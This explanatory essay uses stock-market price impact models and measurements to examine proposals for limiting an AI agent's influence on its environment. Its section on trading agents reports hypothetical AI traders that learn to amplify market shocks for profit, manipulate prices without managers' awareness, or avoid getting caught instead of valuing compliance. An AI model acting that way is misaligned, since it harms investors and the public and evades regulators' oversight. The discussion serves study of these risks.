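# Limiting an AI agent's influence on its environment: what price impact in markets shows

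## What does it mean to limit an agent's influence, and why study it in markets?

In AI safety research, an impact limit is a rule that penalises or caps the changes an AI system causes in the world. Researchers hope that a system that changes less will also do less damage, including to things its designers forgot to protect. But useful work also changes the world, so someone has to decide which changes count, find a way to measure them, and accept that the system can do less. Stock traders face a narrow version of this problem, because buying a large number of shares pushes up their price. Economists have measured this effect for decades. It costs traders money, and causing it deliberately may be illegal.

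### Agents, side effects and causal influence

In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The goal is usually expressed as a reward, a number that the designers compute from what happens and that the agent learns to maximize. For example, a program that heats a flat might read a thermometer in the hall, adjust the radiator valves, and earn more reward the closer the reading stays to 20 °C. Suppose that over the winter the dry air cracks the soundboard of the tenant's piano. The crack is a side effect, which is a change that the agent causes but that is not part of its task. The reward doesn't depend on the piano, so it gives the program no reason either to protect the piano or to damage it.

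An agent's causal influence on an outcome is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without its action. If Y(a) is the outcome after action a, and Y(0) the outcome without it, the influence is Y(a) − Y(0). Suppose the hall warms from 15 to 20 degrees over a morning, and the sun through the windows would have brought it to 18 anyway. The program's influence on the temperature is then 2 degrees, although the temperature rose by 5.

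Nobody can observe both terms, because the morning happens only once. But the landlord could estimate the average influence by tossing a coin each morning, running the heating only on heads, and taking the difference between the average outcomes on heads and tails mornings. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, applies the same logic to the separate decisions within an agent's run. It uses randomised runs to estimate how much intervening at a given group of similar decisions would change the expected final outcome, without replaying the same run both ways. The method only measures outcomes that somebody has chosen to record, so it would miss a cracked piano if nobody thought to check the piano.

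"Without the action" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the heating is off, or that it stays at whatever setting the tenant left the night before, and the answer depends on which baseline we choose.

### Changing little, having no incentive, doing no harm

Discussions of impact often run together three aims that come apart even in a flat.

One aim of limiting an agent's influence is for it to change little in its environment overall. A daily cap on the heat the program may use would serve that aim and might also protect the piano.

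Suppose the program discovers that it can earn full reward by warming only the radiator under the thermometer, leaving the bedrooms at 12 degrees. This changes less in the flat than heating every room would, so a cap on heat would not prevent it and may even encourage it. The problem is the program's incentive. Safety researchers say an agent has a control incentive over a variable when it can raise its reward by influencing that variable. Some control incentives are intended, since the landlord does want the program to warm the hall. The one over the thermometer's immediate surroundings is a mistake, which can be fixed by changing what the reward depends on, for example by averaging thermometers in every room. That change would not help the piano, because the program never had a control incentive over it.

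Harm is different from influence because it depends on who is worse off and by how much. If the program leaves the heating off on a night of hard frost and the pipes burst, it has zero influence measured against a baseline of doing nothing, even though the tenant's home is flooded. Warming every room for a newborn baby, on the other hand, is a large change that nobody objects to.

A designer who asks for "low impact" may want any of these. The distinction matters in markets because a rule can reduce a trader's effect on prices without making that effect unprofitable, and a trader can move a price a lot without harming anyone in particular.

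### How an order moves a price

An order is an instruction to buy or sell some quantity of an asset, either at the best price available or only at a stated price or better. An exchange keeps a list of unfilled orders. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares of a company at £10.00, another 500 at £10.01 and 700 more at £10.02. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares at once buys all 300 at £10.00, all 500 at £10.01 and 200 at £10.02. The total is £10,009, whereas 1,000 shares at the starting price would have cost £10,000. The extra £9 is the buyer's execution cost, the loss from trading at worse prices than the starting price. The cheapest remaining offer is now £10.02, so the next buyer pays that price.

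Prices tend to rise after someone buys, and using up the cheapest offers only partly explains this. *Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2017), a survey written at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, gives three possible reasons. The buyer may have forecast a rise that was coming anyway, in which case the purchase has no effect. The purchase may reveal private information, which leads other traders to revise their view of what the asset is worth. Because trades are anonymous, other traders have to allow for the chance that any order is informed, so even an uninformed order moves the price. Or the effect may be statistical, in that adding one buy order to a random stream of orders, with everything else held constant, raises the price on average.

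These cases are hard to tell apart in the data, and Bouchaud's definition of price impact does not distinguish them. He defines it as the correlation between an incoming order and the price change that follows. That definition is too loose for limiting influence, because it would penalize a good forecaster for price rises the forecaster did not cause. The stricter, causal definition is the change in an asset's price caused by someone's orders, compared with the price had they not traded. The price path that would have occurred without the trader is called the unaffected price, and nobody ever observes it.

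Bouchaud notes that even in markets known for easy trading, the volume on offer at any moment is very small. A fund that wants a million shares therefore splits its order into many small ones and places them over hours, days or sometimes weeks, giving new sellers time to appear. Researchers call the whole series a metaorder. Meanwhile, the price also moves for reasons unrelated to the fund. The usual size of those movements over a given period is the asset's volatility, which practitioners measure as the standard deviation of its percentage price changes.

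### Why markets suit the test

We can measure a trader's influence on a price in pence or as a percentage, compare it across traders, and set it against the money the trader made. We have no agreed unit for adding up effects such as a cracked piano, a burst pipe and a cold bedroom.

Markets also supply many trials. Take a share with a daily volatility of 2% and orders that each push its price up by 0.1% within the day. In a single day the push is invisible. Averaged over 400 such orders on separate days, the random part shrinks to 2% divided by the square root of 400, which is 0.1%, the same size as the effect; after 1,600 orders it is half that. Large trading firms place enough orders to measure their own impact in roughly this way. (The arithmetic assumes that the orders do not fall on days when the price was about to rise anyway. A fund that chooses its moments well breaks that assumption,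 and more data will not repair it.)

A trader's first purchase raises the price of the second, so the trader already bears something like a penalty on influence, even though no designer wrote one. The penalty covers only part of the effect. In the example above, the large buyer lost £9, but a stranger who bought 100 shares a moment later paid £1,002 for what had cost £1,000, and the large buyer did not pay that extra £2. How a trader behaves when the penalty is partial, or when another holding turns it into a gain, is close to what a designer of impact penalties would want to know.

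Finally, deliberate influence can be illegal, so lawyers have had to define which kinds are objectionable. Slides on trading agents by the computer scientist Wellman (2016) give the US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of manipulation: intentional conduct meant to deceive investors by controlling or artificially affecting the market for a security. They also give the statutory definition of spoofing, which is bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before anyone can accept. One chart in the slides shows a spoofing pattern lasting about six tenths of a second. A pension fund that has to sell a large stake to pay its pensioners may push the price down much further and for much longer, and it loses money by doing so. A rule based only on the size of the effect would penalize the pension fund.

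Very little published work directly connects price impact to the safety proposals, so the parallels between radiators and share prices are inferences. A price is also an unusually simple thing to influence. But if a limit on influence fails in a market, where there is one number to measure and decades of records, there is little reason to expect it to work better in a flat.

### Trading agents as an alignment problem

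Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. The idea that trading agents raise this problem is about a decade old. Wellman ranked the things such agents might do by how aggressive they are. Attempts to enlarge profit opportunities by setting off market movements on purpose, such as spoofing, ranked high on the scale. Attempts to create new opportunities, for instance by deliberately fragmenting markets, ranked higher, and malicious subversion ranked highest.

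*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) is the fullest early statement on this subject from a financial authority. It is a speech by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the stability of the UK financial system. Hall starts from a familiar point in AI safety, that an agent pursues whatever measure its designers put in the reward, and that this measure can differ from what they care about if it is only a proxy. In a market, the measure is the trader's return, while the public wants a stable market with reliable prices.

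Hall then imagines two trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and buys when the price is too low. This moves the price towards fair value, which helps everyone else who relies on the price. "Flo" studies the other traders, predicts what they will be forced to do next, and trades before they do, even when this drives the price further from fair value. Flo profits from sudden shifts in supply and demand, and Hall asks why, having learned that, it would not act to make them larger or more frequent. At the extreme, it would have a reason to amplify any shock to the market, and this tendency might stay hidden on ordinary days.

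Human traders already have this incentive in principle, as Hall concedes, and rules against market abuse exist to deal with it. Hall suggests training such programs on the rule book, and then testing whether a program is "valuing regulatory compliance itself, rather than just not getting caught". The speech is a thought experiment about possible future systems, and Hall said that nothing of the kind was visible in the market at the time. Val and Flo both work by moving prices, so a cap on price impact would restrain them equally, though only one of them is dangerous. Hall did not devise the pair to make this point.

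Hall spoke in a personal capacity, but in April 2025 the committee officially raised the same concern in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*. It wrote that trading models might learn that stress events raise their profits and act to make such events more likely, and that manipulation could emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness. A year later the Dutch markets regulator warned that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026).

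The remedies under discussion include both restricting what an agent does and changing what it gains. In February 2026 ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, issued a non-binding briefing for supervisors on algorithmic trading. It covers, among other things, pre-trade controls, which are checks an order must pass before it reaches the exchange. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility in the speech *Agents of change* of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, and asked whether trading agents' objectives could incorporate public policy goals. Breeden added that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

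It is unclear how close any of this is. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk at present from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority a year later found that 46% of responding financial firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Those figures cover financial services in general, and Breeden said that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. However, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, said that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, both singly and in groups. Central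 banks are building a simulated market to study how agents based on large language models manage portfolios, according to a June announcement by the BIS (2026), the central banks' own bank.

Whether limits on influence would help with a program like Flo depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can estimate a trader's effect on a price well enough to charge for it, since no one can observe what the price would have been without that effect. The second is whether a limit would remove the profit from manipulation or only make the manipulation smaller and slower. The third is how much ability would be lost, which is the issue in Val's case.

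## How do execution-cost models describe a trader's effect on prices?

To estimate how far a trader moved a price, we need to assume how trades move prices and how long the effect lasts. Economists and trading firms have built models of this, mostly to estimate what a large order will cost. In the simplest models, every order moves the price permanently, because it might come from someone with private information. Later models separate a permanent effect from a temporary one, and the more realistic ones let each trade's effect fade gradually.

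### Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market with three kinds of participant. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price and compete to take the other side of everyone's orders. They see only the net order flow, which is total purchases minus total sales, and cannot tell how much of it came from the insider.

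Suppose the market makers expect a share to be worth £10, with a standard deviation of £1, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. If the net flow is positive, the insider is probably buying, so the market makers raise the price. When these quantities follow normal distributions, the price at which market makers break even on average is a straight line:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

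Here p₀ is the expected value before trading, x is the insider's order and u is the noise traders' order. The slope λ is the price impact of one share, and equals half the standard deviation of the value divided by the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. In this example λ is £0.00005, so a net purchase of 10,000 shares raises the price by 50p.

The insider also knows the slope λ. If the share is really worth £11, an order for x shares brings an expected profit of (11 − 10 − λx)x, which is largest at x = 10,000. The insider expects to pay £10.50 a share and make £5,000. If orders didn't move the price, the insider would buy without limit. The expected price is halfway between £10 and the true value, and Kyle shows that one round of trading always puts half of the insider's information into the price. With many rounds, the insider spreads the orders out, and by the end the price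 reflects everything the insider knew.

Making an agent's individual actions less powerful may not restrain it, because the agent can respond by acting on a larger scale. In the model, if noise trading doubles, λ halves, so each share the insider buys moves the price half as much. The insider then buys twice as many shares, which leaves the total effect on the price the same and doubles the insider's profit. Since market makers break even over many rounds, that profit comes from the noise traders.

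### Permanent and temporary impact

Kyle's insider decides how much to buy, whereas a fund's trading desk is usually told how much to trade and decides only when. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) models the desk's problem, and most later work on execution builds on it. It divides price impact into permanent and temporary parts. Permanent impact changes the market price and lasts at least until the order is finished. Temporary impact worsens the price only for the shares being traded at that moment.

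Say a fund has to sell X shares in several periods, each lasting τ days, and sells nₖ shares in period k. The market price S then moves as follows:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + σ√τ ξₖ − γnₖ

The term σ√τ ξₖ is a random movement whose size depends on the volatility σ. The term γnₖ is permanent impact, a drop of γ dollars for each share sold. The price the fund actually receives is lower than the market price at the start of the period:

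S̃ₖ = Sₖ₋₁ − ε − (η/τ)nₖ

In this equation, ε is a fixed cost per share, such as half the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best prices at which one can sell and buy). The last term is temporary impact, which grows with the speed of selling. Without the fixed cost and both impact terms, the price follows a random walk. This is the unaffected price, which *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool* (Klöck, Schied and Sun, 2012) includes explicitly in its version of the model.

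The expected cost of permanent impact is ½γX². The first share sells before the fund has lowered the price, and the last sells after the price has dropped by almost γX, so the average loss is ½γX on each of the X shares. The cost is the same whether the fund takes an hour or a month, because the drop at any point depends only on how many shares it has already sold.

Temporary impact does depend on the timing. In each period the fund loses (η/τ)nₖ on each of nₖ shares, or (η/τ)nₖ² altogether. Doubling the speed doubles the loss on every share. Adding the pieces together gives the expected execution cost:

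E = ½γX² + εX + (η̃/τ) Σnₖ²

The coefficient η̃ is η − ½γτ. The small correction, ½γτ, is needed because the fund sells in blocks, and a block's permanent impact does not lower the price at which that block sells. Almgren and Chriss put this correction in the temporary term, so the permanent term is the same for every schedule.

### One million shares in five days or ten

Almgren and Chriss illustrated the model with a $50 share that trades 5 million times a day, with a daily volatility of 95 cents and a bid-ask spread of 12.5 cents. They assumed that selling 1% of the daily volume temporarily lowers the price by one spread, and that selling 10% permanently lowers it by one spread. This gives η = 0.0000025 and γ = 0.00000025, with ε at 6.25 cents. They chose round numbers for the example rather than estimating them from trading records.

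In their example, the fund sells one million shares, worth $50 million, in five daily blocks. The table applies their formulas to five equal blocks, then to the same order spread over ten days.

| | Five days | Ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold per day | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Permanent impact cost | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Fixed cost | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| Temporary impact cost | $475,000 | $237,500 |
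| Total expected cost | $662,500 | $425,000 |
| Standard deviation of the cost | $1.04 million | $1.60 million |

Taking twice as long to sell halves the temporary cost, which saves $237,500. The permanent cost does not change, and in both cases the share price ends up 25 cents lower than it would have been. The fund can reduce its lasting effect on the price only by selling fewer shares.

The fund would save the most by taking as long as it can, but while it waits, it still holds shares whose price moves at random (the last row of the table). Over ten days, those movements can easily outweigh the saving.

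### The best schedule

If xₖ is the number of shares the fund still holds after period k, the variance of its cost is σ²τ Σxₖ². Almgren and Chriss have the fund minimise E + rV, where V is this variance and r is the fund's risk aversion, meaning how many dollars of expected cost it would accept to remove one unit of variance. (They write it as λ, which is already taken here by Kyle's slope.)

To find the best schedule, consider delaying the sale of one share from one period to the next. The delay saves temporary impact if the fund is selling faster now than it will be later. It also adds risk, in proportion to the number of shares the fund still holds. At the best schedule the two effects cancel, which gives this condition:

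(nₖ − nₖ₊₁)/τ² = (rσ²/η̃) xₖ

So the fund should slow down from each period to the next by an amount proportional to what it has left. When the periods are very short, the solution is a smooth curve, which Gatheral (2011), in *Optimal order execution*, derives in a few lines:

x(t) = X sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ = σ√(r/η)

T is the time allowed, and sinh z is short for (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. The curve starts steeply and flattens out. A larger κ makes the start steeper, so the fund sells sooner if the share is volatile or the fund dislikes risk, and later if temporary impact is expensive. If the fund doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the curve becomes a straight line, so the fund sells the same number of shares in every period. *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (Karpe, 2020) recounts that Bertsimas and Lo had already found, in a simpler model, that selling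 equal amounts each period minimises expected cost.

With the risk aversion in Almgren and Chriss's example (r = 0.000001 per dollar), κ is about 0.6 per day. Over five days, the fund sells roughly 458,000 shares on the first day, then 252,000, 142,000, 86,000 and 62,000. Its expected cost rises to about $911,000, but the standard deviation of that cost falls from $1.04 million to about $603,000. Allowing ten days changes little, since the fund would still sell about 455,000 shares on the first day.

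The trader can fix the whole schedule before trading begins, because in this model past price movements don't help predict future ones. The model's weakest assumption, as Almgren and Chriss acknowledged, is that temporary impact is linear. This implies that a fund with ten million shares should sell the same fraction each day as a fund with one million, whereas measurements of large orders suggest that impact grows more like the square root of order size.

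### Impact that fades

Real impact doesn't divide neatly into a permanent part and a part that vanishes before the next trade. Bouchaud gives a reason it can't all be permanent. Funds split up their large orders, so a purchase tends to be followed by more purchases, and this pattern persists over thousands of trades. If each purchase raised the price permanently, prices would show long, predictable trends. They mostly don't, so each trade's effect must shrink as later trades arrive.

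Transient impact models, also known as propagator models, build this in. The price is the starting price plus the remaining effects of all past trades, plus noise:

S(t) = S₀ + Σ f(vᵢ) G(t − tᵢ) + noise

The function f gives the immediate effect of a trade of size vᵢ, with a sign for buying or selling. G gives the fraction of that effect that remains after a given time. Barzykin and Lillo (2019) point out in *Optimal VWAP execution under transient price impact* that the Almgren–Chriss model corresponds to a constant G plus a separate temporary cost. To cancel out the persistence Bouchaud reports for stocks, G has to fall very slowly, roughly as one over the fourth root of the number of later trades. At that rate, the effect left after 100 trades would take another 1,500 trades to halve.

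Many models use exponential fading instead, because it is easier to handle. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) uses it in its execution simulator. Gatheral works out the cheapest schedule under exponential fading, in a model by Obizhaeva and Wang. The fund sells one block at the start, then sells at a constant rate, and finishes with another block of the same size. If half of the impact fades each day, the million shares divide into blocks of about 183,000 at each end and about 127,000 a day in between. The first block pushes the price down, and the steady selling then replaces the impact as it fades, so the discount stays constant. The fund can sell a large block at the end because it has no later sales that the lower price would affect.

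When impact fades more slowly, as a power of time, the cheapest schedule is U-shaped. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) compared these predictions with real orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. It found one group of orders with a nearly uniform pace and another with a U shape, but treats the match as only qualitative.

In the Almgren–Chriss model, a slow seller changes the price permanently by as much as a fast one. If all impact eventually fades, a slow seller can keep the largest displacement of the price much smaller, although the price stays displaced for longer. It is still unclear how much of the fading is real. *Is price-impact decay statistically identifiable by propagator estimation?* (2026) argues that, because prices behave almost like a random walk, the usual way of fitting G forces it to fade. Some combinations of f and G would also let a trader make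 money by pushing the price up and down, so a usable model has to rule them out.

### What the fund pays and what others lose

Execution cost acts as the fund's impact penalty. In the Almgren–Chriss model, the temporary part of this cost rises with the square of the fund's trading speed, so the fund spreads out its sales. But it will accept a larger effect on prices in return for something it wants, such as lower risk. In the five-day example, a fund that didn't mind risk would sell 200,000 shares on the first day, while the risk-averse fund sells more than twice as many and so has a larger immediate effect on prices, even though it is the more cautious agent.

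Execution cost is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the fund's temporary cost is a gain for the traders who buy its shares at a discount, many of whom do this for a living. Execution cost also excludes the losses of other people selling at the same time.

*Algorithmic Aspects of Strategic Trading* (Kearns and Shi, 2025) models several traders in one market, where each trader's cost depends on everyone's temporary and permanent impact. In one example, two traders each have to buy ten shares within five days. Suppose permanent impact has twice the weight of temporary impact. By the paper's formula, each trader pays 200 units if both buy two shares a day. If one buys all ten on the first day while the other continues at two a day, the first pays 120 and the second 280. The early buyer has shifted 80 units of cost to the other trader. Both have the same reason to go first, so in equilibrium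 both buy everything on the first day. Each then pays 200 again, but together they buy 20 shares that day instead of 4.

In that example the harm falls on another trader, who can respond, but it can also fall on someone who isn't trading. For example, the owner of a family firm might have borrowed money against 100,000 of the $50 shares in the Almgren–Chriss example, under a contract that lets the lender take the shares at the day's trading price if that price falls below $49. If temporary impact affects the price for everyone, as Kearns and Shi assume, and ignoring random movements for now, the 458,000 shares that the risk-averse fund sells on the first day push the price down by about $1.15 to $48.85, and the lender takes the owner's shares. Once the fund has finished selling, the price settles at $49.75. The owner has lost about 90 cents a share, or $90,000, and the lender has gained the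 same amount.

The fund could have prevented this by selling 400,000 shares on the first day and the rest over the next four, which would have kept the price at $49. That schedule would have lowered its expected execution cost by about $67,000 but carried more risk. Given how the fund weighs cost against risk, the change would have left it worse off by the equivalent of about $15,000. The fund won't accept that to save a stranger $90,000, because it minimises only its own cost and risk.

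A small increase in the fund's impact costs would not reliably fix this. The owner's loss jumps from nothing to about $75,000 when the fund's first-day sale passes 400,000 shares, while the fund's own cost rises smoothly through that point. A regulator would have to know about the loan to set the right charge. The owner could try to recover the money from the fund, but the share price moves by about 95 cents on an ordinary day, so it would be hard to prove that the fund's selling caused the drop.

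## Can a trader's effect on prices be measured?

The owner of the family firm can see that the share price fell, and may even learn how many shares the fund sold that day, but can't see what the price would have been without those sales. Researchers have this problem with every order, so they average over a great many orders. The averages follow a simple rule, but they are much less informative about the effect of any particular order.

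### The price nobody sees

Exchanges record actual prices but not the unaffected price. Even its volatility is unobservable, as Bonart (2026) notes in *Diffusive in plain sight*.

The average price change while a trader is buying can overstate the trader's influence. Suppose a fund's purchases push the price up by 0.2% on average. The fund buys only when it expects a rise, and it forecasts well enough that the price would have risen by an average of 0.1% anyway. The average rise while it buys will be 0.3%, which overstates its influence by half.

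Other habits bias the estimate downwards. If a trader buys more when the price dips and less when it rises, large purchases tend to coincide with small price rises. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, found that impact seemed to level off or even fall for orders above about a tenth of the day's volume. They left those orders out of their analysis because this habit was the most likely explanation.

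In a simulated market, researchers can set the amount of trading themselves and see its true effect on prices. *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (2026) compared this effect with the estimate from an ordinary regression of price changes on trading. When trading was unrelated to where the price was heading, the estimate was about 43% too low, because trading fluctuated too quickly for its effect to build up fully. As the link between trading and coming price movements grew stronger, the estimate rose until it was 68% too high.

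"Without the trader" is ambiguous, as "without the action" was for the heating program. It could mean that the trader cancels today's order while everyone else behaves as usual, or that the trader was never in the market, in which case other firms would have developed different strategies. Bonart uses the second meaning and applies it to a trader's whole strategy, not to a single order. A follow-up paper, *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026), states the assumption this requires, which is plausible but impossible to check, that prices would still have been unpredictable if the trader had never traded.

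### The square-root law

Despite these difficulties, trading records from many markets fit one formula, known as the square-root law:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

I is the average percentage price change from the start to the end of a metaorder, counted as positive when the price moves in the direction of the trade. Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number of shares the whole market trades in a day, and σ is the daily volatility. Y is a constant, typically between 0.5 and 1.

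If daily volatility σ is 2% and the constant Y is 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, and an order for 4% moves it by 0.4%. In Kyle's model, an order four times as large would have four times the effect. The square-root relationship also holds while the order is being executed, so the first quarter of the shares produces half of the final impact.

The time taken to trade does not appear in the formula. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two orders of the same size. One makes up 0.1% of trading while it lasts and the other 1%, so the second finishes in a tenth of the time, yet both move the price by about the same amount. A standard propagator model that reproduces the square root would give the faster order about 3.2 times the impact, a difference they think would be impossible to miss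 in the data.

The square-root law conflicts with the Almgren–Chriss model, in which temporary impact depends on trading speed. If the law is right, a trader who wants to reduce the peak effect on the price would have to trade less, because trading more slowly does little, at least for orders that are a modest share of the market.

### How many orders it takes

We can use the law to work out how much data an estimate needs. A common standard for ruling out chance requires an estimate to be at least two standard errors from zero. For the order that pushes the price by 0.2%, the standard error of the average must therefore be at most 0.1%. With a daily volatility of 2%, that takes 400 orders, as in the earlier example. If Y is 0.5 instead of 1, it takes 1,600.

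In general, the number of orders needed is

N = 4V/(Y²Q)

An order's effect on the price is no easier to measure in a quiet share than in a volatile one, because the effect and the noise both grow in proportion to volatility. The effect of a small order is much harder to measure. An order for 0.01% of the day's volume would have to be repeated 40,000 times.

Measuring over a shorter period helps. If the trader finishes the 1% order in a tenth of a day, the random price movement has only a tenth of a full day's variance, and 40 orders are enough. But to find out how much of the effect lasts, we have to wait, and the random movement grows while the effect shrinks. If half of the effect remains ten trading days after the order began, detecting it would take about 16,000 orders. If only a tenth remains, it would take about 400,000.

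Researchers still disagree about whether any of the impact is permanent. Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues (2025), in *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?*, attribute this to noise and the slow decay of impact. They add that one metaorder often follows another in the same direction, so the impact of the second can be mistaken for the remaining impact of the first.

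### What trading records show

Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005), in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, studied 29,509 orders that Citigroup's US trading desks handled between December 2001 and June 2003. They selected these from 682,562 orders, mainly by leaving out small orders and less-traded stocks. For each order, they compared the price just before the first trade with the average price of the trades and with the price half an hour after the last trade.

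For any single order, the price was almost as likely to have moved in the trader's favour as against it. The fitted model typically explained less than 1% of the variation in price changes. This roughly matches the noise calculation, since an impact a tenth the size of the random movement accounts for about a hundredth of the variance. The data were barely enough to fit the model to individual stocks, so Almgren and colleagues pooled the data across stocks.

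"Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact" splits impact into a permanent and a temporary part, as in the Almgren–Chriss model. It found that temporary impact grew with the trading rate raised to the power 0.600, with a standard error of 0.038, and so rejected a square root. This doesn't directly contradict the square-root law, which describes the whole price change, not just the temporary part. But in the paper's model, the same order costs more when it is traded faster. Buying a tenth of a day's volume in IBM would cost 0.32% over a tenth of a day and 0.18% over half a day.

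"Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact" estimated that permanent impact grows with trade size raised to the power 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10. Its model uses a power of 1 because the data did not rule that out and, in theory, any other value would let a trader profit from manipulating the price. That was reasonable for a model of trading costs, but anyone who used the model to look for profitable manipulation would find none, because a power of 1 excludes it by assumption.

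A single firm's orders may not be typical. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) avoids this problem by using a complete record of the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, in which anonymous identifiers link each order to a trading account. Sato and Kanazawa treated a trader's consecutive market orders (orders to trade at once at the best available price) in the same direction as one metaorder. They kept only stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders and fitted the exponent separately for each stock. Because the exchange changed its trading system in 2015, they counted the same stock before and after the change as two stocks, which gave 2,299 estimates.

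The exponents for individual stocks averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether the differences between stocks were real, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that followed an exact square-root law for every stock and ran the same estimation on them. The simulated exponents also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so sampling error explains nearly all of the spread. Sato and Kanazawa repeated the test for 1,293 active traders, whose exponents averaged 0.493. These varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.177, but the simulated exponents varied nearly as much (0.167).

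One formula seems to describe traders with very different strategies, which would make a rule based on it much easier to write. A complete survey removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample but not the effect of forecasting, because the recorded price changes still include any movements that the traders correctly predicted.

### The same law with scrambled identities

Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, examined 100 of the most traded stocks and funds in the Tokyo data and found that the law holds even for the small orders that make up a metaorder. Once the market has absorbed a single order of size q, the price has moved in proportion to √q, and the effect then decays as one over the square root of time.

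Together these two square roots produce the law for the whole metaorder. If a trader places n equal orders of size q at regular intervals, the effects remaining at the end add up to a total proportional to √q × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n). For large n, the sum in brackets is about 2√n, so the total is proportional to √(qn), the square root of the metaorder's size.

They then shuffled the trader labels at random among the recorded orders, while keeping each order's time, size and direction. They treated consecutive orders with the same false label and the same direction as a new metaorder, although nobody had planned it. These artificial metaorders followed the same square-root law as the real ones, with the same constant.

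Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is essentially mechanical. Other traders can't see who sent an order, so orders of the same size should have the same average effect, whatever their senders knew. If so, we can estimate an order's average effect without knowing who sent it or why.

The result also means that finding the square-root pattern in a fund's records doesn't show that the fund's decision to trade moved the price. The formula assigns an impact even to artificial metaorders, which nobody decided to place. Shuffling the labels also leaves the sequence of orders and prices unchanged, so if buyers in general tend to arrive just before prices rise, the artificial metaorders will reflect that too.

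Researchers can even do without real labels. In *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) randomly assigned each trade in public records of EuroStoxx index futures to one of a few imaginary traders. This produced about 3 million metaorders, which followed the square-root law from the smallest sizes to sizes ten thousand times larger. When they flipped the direction of trades at random, the impact disappeared. But the constant Y for these futures depended on how many imaginary traders they used, and they could pick a number that gave the realistic value of 0.5. The method therefore reproduces the shape of the law but doesn't independently measure how strong the impact is.

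*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple shares, also without knowing who traded. Vasaikar divided 20 trading days into 30-second intervals and treated each run of intervals in which buying or selling clearly dominated as a metaorder, which gave 1,012 metaorders. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66, and the constant Y was 0.69. But each run mixes orders from several traders. Vasaikar assumes this roughly doubles Y, so the value for a single trader may be closer to 0.34. By the formula above, halving Y quadruples the number of orders needed to detect the effect.

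The price moved in the direction of the dominant side in 86% of these metaorders. When Vasaikar shuffled the buy and sell labels, the figure dropped to 51%, about what chance would give. Volatile prices alone therefore can't explain the pattern, but news that made people buy and also raised the price still could, because shuffling would break that link too.

In the Citigroup data, by contrast, the direction of an order was almost useless for predicting which way the price had moved. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as an order. Vasaikar's metaorders follow the direction in which the whole market was trading, which is easy to see in the price. A Citigroup order was one among many, so its own effect is hard to pick out.

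Models fitted to public data can also wrongly count other traders' activity as a response to one trader. Naviglio and colleagues fitted several models to a month of trading in Microsoft and Amazon shares. Because traders split large orders, called metaorders, into smaller trades, purchases tend to follow purchases. The models treat an extra purchase as the cause of later ones, even though those later buyers had already decided to buy. They therefore predict that the price rises in a straight line throughout a metaorder and hardly falls afterwards, whereas real prices rise more and more slowly and then partly fall back. Naviglio and colleagues got more realistic predictions by assuming that only a fraction of a metaorder's trades prompt other people to trade.

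### Why the law holds

Nobody has settled why impact grows with the square root of order size. Bonart argues that competing traders remove any predictable pattern a trader's orders leave in prices. If the trader has no special information, the remaining impact is a sum of unpredictable steps, and the typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Bouchaud and colleagues reply that a typical size is different from an average. Someone who wins or loses £1 on each of 100 coin tosses will typically end up about £10 away from zero, but the average result is zero. The square-root law describes an average movement in the direction of the trade. They argue that for a typical size to become an average movement, the market would need to detect that a metaorder has started, which is very hard when orders are anonymous. With strongly persistent order flow, they calculate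 that a metaorder making up 1% of trading could stay hidden for about a million trades from anyone who looked only at the sequence of purchases and sales. Other clues, such as the timing and sizes of orders, might reveal it sooner. They suspect that the explanation for the law lies in the volumes that have to balance when people trade.

Without an agreed explanation for the formula, we can't be confident that it will hold for kinds of trading that nobody has measured.

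### Experiments

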